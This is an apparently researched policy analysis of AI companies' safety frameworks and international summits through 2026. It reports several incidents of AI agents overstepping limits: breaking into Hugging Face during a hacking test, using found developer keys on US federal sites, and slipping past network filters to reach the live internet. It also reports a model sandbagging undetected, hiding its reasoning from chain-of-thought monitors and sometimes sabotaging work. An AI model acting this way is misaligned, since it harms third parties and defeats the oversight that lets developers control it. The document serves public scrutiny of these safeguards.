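OpenAI's first pause followed a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each project before allowing it to resume.

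OpenAI also paused some training. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. During it, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and expanded its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

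OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and because of early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company later attributed the two-week pause itself to the break-in, which had not involved Astra.

OpenAI's framework had already warned that a model with High hacking skills and enough independence could get past the company's own restrictions and undermine its ability to manage every other risk. The framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaving models before large-scale internal use. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. A model below the Critical threshold could still do real damage during a test.

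OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and reported that the new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a monitor detects what looks like a serious breach, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

These controls did not prevent a second failure. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most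 capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and attacked the system again to look for others.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, though all the data was already public. Lawmakers and technical experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI warned that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

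OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the September pause ended on 1 October and that new controls have replaced the old ones. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers.

Both pauses came closer to most people's idea of a halt than anything a threshold produced, because they interrupted work on OpenAI's most capable models at considerable expense. But OpenAI began them because its controls had failed, not because a test showed that a model had become too capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, draws a similar lesson. It proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it, ideally in a full safety case. OpenAI admits that a full safety case is an aspiration and that AI developers cannot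 yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

### The Critical rating of Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. On 1 September, after further tests, it confirmed the rating. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

This was the first real test of the strictest part of OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework did not contain such a standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

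| What the framework required or expected | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards and security | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, and continued the rest |
| Apply safeguards during development as well as at release | Isolated Astra from other systems, encrypted saved copies, and monitored all its work with tools |
| Update the framework before any model reached Critical | Announced a revision on 18 August, after finding that Astra might be Critical |
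| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | Judged on 1 September that the safeguards did so |
| Publish its test results and reasoning | Published several statements, a safety overview and a longer report on the model |

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, or at the latest when it confirmed the rating, unless it had already specified a Critical standard, but it did not stop all development. By 18 August, a significant number of projects were still paused, but some training and tests of Astra were running because they met the new requirements.

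OpenAI has a reasonable defense. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the standard in any particular form, and by the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had said that Critical safeguards must stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain Astra if it misbehaved without being asked. If those requirements count as a standard, the reason to halt no longer applied. But OpenAI wrote the standard while it was developing the model, and then judged that the model met it. A standard written in 2025 would have been much better evidence that the company was not fitting the requirement to its plans.

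The new safeguards seem stronger. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders.

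One of OpenAI's safeguards had become less reliable. The company monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. That may be true, but the company was relying more on the model to behave well because its monitoring had become less able to detect misbehavior.

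None of these figures shows whether the remaining risk was below a threshold, because OpenAI has never attached a probability to a threshold. The company instead decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff had supplied the evidence, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI reorganized the people responsible for assessing catastrophic risks just before the most difficult assessment they had faced.

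### The British test of both Astra models

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and gave it the same Critical rating. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a test of whether either model could find its own way into a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network, which contained no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

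Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The institute considered the result consistent with OpenAI's rating.

The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company would probably be harder to attack. Even so, the gap between Astra and Sol supports OpenAI's decision to put them on different sides of the threshold.

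The test does not show that OpenAI was right to release either model. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the test could not measure residual risk. The results also appeared about three months after the public first got access to GPT-6 Astra, so readers could not use them to judge the original decision when it was made.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

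Anthropic no longer promises to pause, so its new policy depends on outsiders being able to check its Risk Reports. METR's reviews of the August 2026 report are the best evidence so far on whether outsiders can do that.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Three of the argument's eight main claims are that the models probably have no powerful hidden abilities, that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model, and that it would probably catch many kinds of harmful behavior. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which would make their good behavior in tests less reassuring.

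METR's first review, published on 20 October, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed with much of its reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

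METR's review was fairly light. METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

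METR had much better access for its next review, on the risk that models would greatly speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, used extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material was important to the findings.

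METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger. Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous Risk Report. A change can clarify a threshold as well as weaken it, but frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed it.

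These reviews show that outsiders can usefully check a company's judgment, by finding weak arguments and disagreeing publicly about a threshold, if the company gives them enough access. But Anthropic chose to admit METR and set the terms, and METR could not overrule it. OpenAI's decision that Astra's safeguards were sufficient has had no published review of this kind.

### Did the thresholds change what companies did?

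The evidence that thresholds changed companies' behavior is strongest where a company acted on the same day it made a judgment about a threshold. OpenAI did so on 7 August, when it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools and paused Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. The threshold was not the only influence, because OpenAI had already been tightening security after the Hugging Face break-in. But the break-in alone does not explain why OpenAI singled out Astra, which was not involved in it. The decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent also suggest that thresholds affected behavior, since nobody had yet shown that either model was dangerous enough to reach its threshold.

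The thresholds also gave the public information. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical and announced this within a day, almost four weeks before releasing the model. Without the framework, the company would have had no agreed term for its finding and much less reason to announce it.

A critic can answer that companies tended to change their rules just as the rules were about to become burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first needed it, and abandoned its promise to pause two months before it announced its most dangerous model for hacking. OpenAI added its exception for competitors three months before its first High rating for biology, and began rewriting its framework only when Astra was close to the highest level. xAI dropped its draft thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded some of them.

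Companies learn most about a danger when their models approach it, so that is also when an honest company would discover that its rules were badly written. The timing of a revision therefore does not prove bad faith. Whether the revision tightened or loosened the company's obligations is more useful evidence, and here the record is mixed. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 made development slower and more expensive. Anthropic's changes in February removed its most demanding promise but introduced the reports that allowed METR to criticize it. The narrower security standard and OpenAI's exception for competitors only loosened requirements.

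Both readings are therefore partly right, each about a different kind of promise. The companies mostly kept their promises to add safeguards at a threshold, even when the evidence was uncertain and the safeguards were costly. Their record on promises to stop is much worse. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to act on it, and OpenAI interpreted its own in a way that let some work on Astra continue.

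No signatory has publicly abandoned a model because its framework required it to. A company might have done so quietly, since outsiders rarely hear about models that are never released. In every public case, the developer found safeguards or a limited form of release that it considered good enough. OpenAI did so in less than four weeks for Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

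## How the Paris and New Delhi summits followed up

In all of these cases, companies either applied thresholds they had written themselves or had none to apply. Governments had meant to provide thresholds to compare them with. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies announced their pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, they promised to work on their own thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025.

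### The governments' half of the Seoul bargain

The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

That wording commits governments to very little, since they could have satisfied it by circulating a draft that none of them adopted. The UK government used stronger language when it announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", as the ministers had not called the thresholds shared. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* used the even stronger term "red lines" in its headline.

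Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on the level at which risks become severe.

A government threshold of this kind would apply to a model before its developer adds safeguards, so it would show when a model needs strong ones. It would not show whether those safeguards are good enough, which the halt clause depends on. But it could have removed differences between companies' thresholds, such as Anthropic's lack of one for cyberattacks.

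The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. The first is a model that can meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model that can, or tends to, evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without permission.

The second example is broader than most company thresholds, which concern only what a model can do. Two models might be equally good at deceiving people, but only one might do it without being asked. Neither example covers cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI issued its first Critical rating two years later.

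China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024). The other five countries where the eventual company signatories are based all joined. Shared thresholds would therefore have had the backing of the home governments of 17 of the 20 companies, including all 11 American ones.

### What the Paris statement left out

A working group on AI governance met for seven months before the Paris summit. It included 29 countries, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, roughly the mix the ministers had wanted for the work on thresholds. But its Indian and French co-chairs describe a different, broader task, which was to map the needs of AI governance, including safety frameworks, and find points of consensus on matters from technical standards to public policy (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial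 Intelligence Governance*).

The week before the Paris summit, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published a draft of the leaders' statement, dated 30 January 2025, in an article titled *Leaked*. The draft's six priorities included wider access to AI, competitive markets, good jobs and environmental sustainability. Another was to make AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and "safe, secure and trustworthy". The draft contained no thresholds for severe risk and no plan for developing any.

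The draft mentioned Seoul in a sentence that commended the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, noting a commitment means acknowledging that it exists. The leaders did not ask which companies had met their deadline for publishing frameworks.

The final statement was no better on thresholds. Australia signed in both Seoul and Paris, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the new text as building on the earlier declarations. This is fair for general themes such as inclusion and international cooperation, which the Seoul ministers had also endorsed, but not for the work on thresholds, the one task they had specifically scheduled for Paris.

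| | Seoul ministers | Paris leaders | New Delhi leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 May 2024 | 11 February 2025 | 21 February 2026 |
| Support | 27 countries and the EU | About 60 countries and regional blocs | 88 countries and international organizations at first |
| United States | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| China | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
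| Main provision on safety | Proposals for severe-risk thresholds | Acknowledgment of earlier voluntary commitments | A shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks |

### Why Britain and the United States declined to sign in Paris

Britain had brokered the companies' pledge, so it had more reason than most countries to object that the Paris statement ignored thresholds. But in Britain's official explanation, a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the government minister Twycross (2025) did not mention thresholds or the Seoul commitments. Twycross wrote that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and wanted the statement to deal with harder questions about national security.

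The United States gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors. It said the two countries had apparently refused for opposite reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

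Vice President JD Vance was clearer about the new administration's priorities. He told the other leaders that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Some people thought the summits needed this change. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation in favor of innovation that needs no prior permission. On this view, the disappearance of the thresholds was an improvement, because limits that governments agree to study can later become rules that slow down useful products. But the Seoul ministers had proposed to study only the most severe risks of the most advanced models, so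 nearly all AI products would be unaffected.

### How Paris treated the company frameworks

The British founders of the summit series intended it partly as a place for leading companies to present their safety frameworks and improve them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defense and security think tank RUSI, that participating organizations instead hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around Paris. He adds that the first International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts had just completed, was discussed in a back room.

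According to CSIS, many signatories had met the deadline, but none presented its framework at the main event. The companies used the stage to talk about innovation and show off new products instead.

A public session could have been useful even if nobody had the power to penalize a company. Meta and Microsoft had published their frameworks only days earlier, and governments and other developers could have asked them how they chose their thresholds. The French government could also have asked Mistral, the only French signatory, why it had not published a framework.

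In a statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He welcomed the companies' safety plans but argued that governments should enforce transparency about them and support efforts, including by outside evaluators, to measure dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had a commercial interest in enforced transparency, since it already published its policy and some competitors did not, though Amodei was also asking for more scrutiny of his own company.

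Safety researchers and campaigners criticized the draft more harshly. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that it contained little except platitudes and nothing concrete about government testing. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it. Critics also objected to the attitude of Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for the French government and had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was no evidence.

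That dismissal was premature even on the evidence available in early 2025. Anthropic was already reporting evidence that models could deceive their users, and within four months it could not rule out that its newest model would help novices make weapons. Bouverot could reasonably have said that experts disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but that disagreement would have been a reason to work on thresholds.

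### The French case for a broader summit

Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people representing 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. Most of those countries have no company that can build a frontier model, and little influence over the few companies that can. But they all have workers whose jobs may change and electricity grids that may have to supply data centers. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) emphasized AI's potential in health, education and work as well as the challenges it creates.

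The wider agenda produced some results. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and agreed to create a network to study AI's effects on jobs. They also launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. Ninety-one partners, including 37 technology companies, joined a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, according to the French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

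Some independent groups valued this work. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated systems affect society, judged in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that sustainability had entered international politics and was "there to stay". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, called the energy observatory an important step forward but also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

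In his closing speech, President Emmanuel Macron favored cutting red tape but said that rules were still necessary for trustworthy AI, the German broadcaster DW reported.

There are strong reasons to discuss these subjects, but they do not explain why the work on thresholds had to stop. The Seoul ministers had also given innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety, and their statement still included a plan for thresholds. France could have kept a small group working on severe risks while everyone else discussed jobs and energy.

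Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, thinks it would be a mistake to force extreme risks back into a broad summit, because communities with different priorities would get in each other's way and produce diluted agreements. He would give safety and security a separate channel that closely involves technical experts, and he expects the United States would find this narrower process easier to accept. If he is right, France's error was to drop the threshold work without making sure someone else would take it up.

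### The New Delhi commitments

India hosted the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. On 19 February, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a second voluntary pledge by AI companies. The pledge contains two promises.

The first promise is that companies will publish anonymized statistics on how people use their AI services, so that governments can see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. Companies can publish the data themselves or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*). The second promise is to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and cultures, particularly those that existing tests neglect.

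| | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep severe risks below a threshold | Measure AI's use and make it work in more languages |
| First deadline | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Usage data by the next summit |
| Expected form of reporting | Each company's published framework | Existing channels, such as the Hiroshima reporting framework |
| Strongest obligation | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot control | To publish data and improve tests |

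*India's AI Trajectory* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 participants. Seven had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, are Indian. The seven had all published safety frameworks, so the list includes none of the Seoul signatories that had not.

Companies can report their progress through the Hiroshima reporting framework. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes how the G7, a group of large advanced economies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 and later asked the OECD to find ways to monitor its use. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The OECD warns that taking part is voluntary and doesn't amount to compliance with any other framework.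 A company could therefore submit a report without showing that it had kept its New Delhi promises.

Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) at the Brookings Institution reviewed the first round of these reports a month before the summit. They found that writing the reports was useful to companies, and that the flexible format let many kinds of organization take part. The same flexibility made the reports hard to compare, and it was unclear who was supposed to read them or why. The New Delhi pledge is likely to have the same problems, although usage statistics should be easier to compare than descriptions of a company's safety practices.

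The New Delhi pledge, as The Asia Group and Kumar describe it, does not mention thresholds or the Seoul commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The pledge covered other matters and did not cancel anything that companies had promised in Seoul.

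Both promises could still help with severe risks if companies interpreted them broadly. Testing in more languages could reveal where safeguards fail. For example, a model might refuse a question about pathogens in English but answer it in Hausa, which developers may rarely test. Usage data could also show how often people try to misuse a model, one of the numbers needed to set a risk threshold and one that outsiders can hardly estimate. But the stated purposes are to make AI useful to more people and to study its economic effects, so companies can keep both promises without testing safeguards or counting attempts at misuse.

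### The leaders' declaration and American support

The leaders' New Delhi Declaration came out on 21 February, a day after the summit ended. At first 88 countries and international organizations adopted it, and a few more joined later. The adopters included the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran.

The declaration is not binding. One of its seven pillars is "secure and trusted AI", according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. The main product under that pillar is the Trusted AI Commons, which will collect technical tools, benchmarks and good practices for safe AI. A developer could use these to test a model against its own threshold, but they will not show how much risk is too much.

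Despite its support, the US government still opposed international oversight. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, rejected centralized global governance in his speech at the summit. He encouraged countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology. The United States and India also agreed to favor growth over restriction in their regulation.

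The declaration was probably easy to sign because it committed signatories to so little. The Asia Group considers this a strength, since voluntary frameworks allow many more countries to help shape international norms. But Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, found the operational details thin. Britain signed even though it had rejected the Paris statement partly for lacking practical clarity.

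Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the New Delhi summit's results "not completely inconsequential", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). He thought it mattered most that there were any commitments at all, and wanted countries to build on them with binding laws to protect people from unacceptable risks. He treated the summit as a possible first step, but it was the fourth in the series, and ministers at the Seoul summit had already begun more specific work.

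### The case for putting access first

India's government argued that AI should be available to everyone, and treated access, inclusion and equity as national goals in a background paper from its Press Information Bureau. As the first host from the Global South, it also wanted the summit to reflect the needs of poorer countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported this aim by calling for a $3 billion global fund for AI.

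Nolan reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country without its own models may have to use ones that work badly in its languages, or a foreign company or government may be able to cut off its hospitals' and public offices' access to AI. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, told the summit that every organization that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Even Yoshua Bengio, a well-known advocate of stronger AI safety measures, thought countries should prepare in case their partners proved untrustworthy.

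A government in this position may see thresholds for severe risk as a concern of rich countries, and also as an obstacle. Supporters of sovereign AI tend to favor models with published weights, because downloading the weights is the surest way to prevent anyone from switching a model off. Developers cannot control a model once its weights are public, so a strict threshold would restrict the most capable open models first.

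This conflict is narrower than it seems. Translation tools, medical assistants and tutoring software do not need the ability to help someone make a weapon, so a threshold for that ability would affect very few of the uses India wanted to encourage. Poorer countries also have a great deal to lose if the threshold is too lax. A pandemic started with help from an American or Chinese model would spread to countries with weak health systems, where it might kill the largest share of people.

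Their governments therefore have good reason to want a say in the thresholds, and New Delhi would have been a good place to discuss them. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere did launch a trustworthy AI network there that plans to do safety research suited to developing countries. The network shows that supporters of access don't have to oppose work on safety.

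### Why nobody followed up

The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host chooses its summit's theme. Britain chose safety, France action and India impact. In an analysis of the New Delhi summit, the Carnegie Endowment describes the result as a gradual shift from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world effects.

The Seoul ministers did not assign the threshold work to a lead country, a drafting group or anyone else. France was one of the 27 countries that made the promise, but it had no duty to put the subject on its summit agenda, and no official was responsible for reminding it. The main text of the Paris summit had already left out the promise when India took over the series.

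The companies' promises received little more follow-up. Britain and South Korea, which had brokered the pledge, were no longer hosts, and when members of the British Parliament asked about compliance in 2025, the government gave no assessment. By the New Delhi summit, Mistral was a year late with its framework. Its chief executive gave a keynote speech there on another subject, and no official process required him to explain the delay. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the pledge remained in place for its 20 signatories, but that its future was uncertain as the summits' focus changed.

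Other international negotiations handle this better. The UN climate conferences also move from country to country, and each host promotes its own priorities. But they have a permanent secretariat, and their rules put unfinished business on the next meeting's agenda. Countries still miss their climate targets, but everyone can see when they do.

The Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which has a chairman, Bengio, and a staff based at Britain's AI Security Institute. The report continued through both changes of host. The French organizers gave it little prominence, but a second full edition came out in 2026. The threshold proposals, by comparison, had no chairman or staff, and the Paris statement included nothing from them.

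Companies also did more than governments to follow up on Seoul. The companies had to produce a specific document by a set date, and outsiders such as METR could check which ones had done so. Most published something. Governments had stated only an ambition to develop proposals together, so no single government was at fault when none appeared. The comparison is imperfect because a company can write its own policy much more easily than 27 countries can agree on one.

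People involved in the summits have noticed the problem. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes the series as increasingly structured and mentions recommendations to institutionalize it further. Some European officials drew the opposite conclusion from Paris and told CSIS that they might ask for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on existing international bodies. Governments would then have had no meeting at which to fulfill the promises they had made for "the next summit".

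### Other explanations

The change of government in Washington is the most obvious alternative explanation. The Biden administration signed the Seoul statement, and the Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit. According to RUSI, The Times reported during the summit that American officials had asked for a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

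However, the timing makes the change of American administration a weak explanation. The Seoul ministers were already calling the next meeting the AI Action Summit in May 2024, almost six months before the American election. The governance working group, with its broad approach, must have started by July. The administration that had signed the statement was also in office for eight of the nearly nine months between the summits, so its successor cannot be the main reason that no proposals were ready.

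The leaked draft is even stronger evidence that the French organizers did not leave out thresholds to please the new American administration. It had plenty of material about the environment and the United Nations, which the United States reportedly wanted to remove, and organizers trying to please the administration would hardly have kept the parts it disliked most. American policy better explains what has happened since. An agreement on thresholds would be worth much less without the home government of 11 of the 20 signatories, and Kratsios made clear in New Delhi that his government did not want such an agreement.

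The hosts also wanted investors to feel confident, so they had little reason to schedule a debate about when AI becomes intolerably dangerous. France announced €109 billion in private investment around its summit, and India's government said it expected more than $200 billion over two years. The largest Indian pledges, $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from Adani, covered longer periods, but they show that the event was meant to attract investment. Some policymakers told Nolan that the Indian summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

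France and India's desire for AI investment probably influenced both agendas. But Britain and South Korea also wanted investment, and South Korea is home to two of the signatories, yet both countries used their summits to obtain promises about severe risks. Commercial interests have so much influence partly because the host controls the agenda. If a standing body had been in charge of unfinished work, France and India could have held their trade fairs while officials elsewhere continued to discuss thresholds.

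A third explanation is that the task was too hard. Specialists comparing company policies in 2026 still could not find a usable common threshold for biological weapons, so ministers were unlikely to manage it in nine months. This may well be why governments had nothing to present in Paris, but it does not explain why they were silent, since they could have published a list of disagreements, a single threshold for the easiest case, or a new deadline.

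The lack of a follow-up mechanism therefore better explains why the promise lapsed without anyone having to account for it than why there was no agreement. A secretariat could not have made the science easier or changed American policy after January 2025, but it could have kept the subject on the agenda and made governments say openly that they were abandoning it.

For now, outsiders are trying to provide some continuity. *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, promotes standardized monitoring of AI's effects, which would support the New Delhi promise on usage data. Companies are due to publish that data by the Geneva summit in June 2027. The governments' promise to propose thresholds for severe risk has had no deadline since the Paris summit.

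## Government-brokered pledges outside the summit series

In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems during tests, governments took up AI safety again, this time outside the summit series. In less than ten weeks, leading companies backed three new texts: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. None appears to repeat the main promise of the Seoul commitments, that companies would set thresholds for intolerable risk and halt if they could not keep a model's risks below them.

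| | Seoul commitments | Joint Commitment | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Who signed | 20 companies | Six American companies and President Trump | Nine companies and nine governments | Companies took part, but the announcement names no signatories |
| Threshold | Each company sets its own | None among its four steps | None | None in its ten headings |
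| Duty to halt | Yes, if mitigations cannot keep risks below the threshold | None among its four steps | Companies must be able to shut models down, but no rule on when | None in its ten headings |
| Who verifies | The company, with outsiders if it chooses | An external auditor and a committee of the board | National authorities and independent evaluators, with qualifications | Nobody |
| After a breach | No penalty | No announced penalty | No stated penalty | No penalty |

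### Who signed

The six companies in the Joint Commitment are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All had already signed the Seoul commitments.

The Paris Call has a more international list, though accounts of it differ. The better guide is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which names nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) and nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

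Five of the nine companies are also Seoul signatories. One of them, Mistral, still had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. OpenAI signed, as did Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all three pledges: the Seoul commitments, the Joint Commitment and the Paris Call. Eleven of the 20 Seoul signatories signed neither of the later pledges. They include all seven from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, the companies that made the Seoul list unusual.

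### Audits in the Joint Commitment

Trump and the companies' leaders signed the Joint Commitment after a meeting at the White House. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the commitment has four parts: an internal safety team, a partnership with an outside evaluator, internal controls, and a committee to review compliance. The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they pursue the aims their developers intended, and to prevent them from hacking into systems when nobody meant them to.

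*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the outside auditor assesses whether these controls work and a committee of the company's board considers the findings. This improves on the Seoul commitments, under which a company could comply by explaining that it involved no outsiders.

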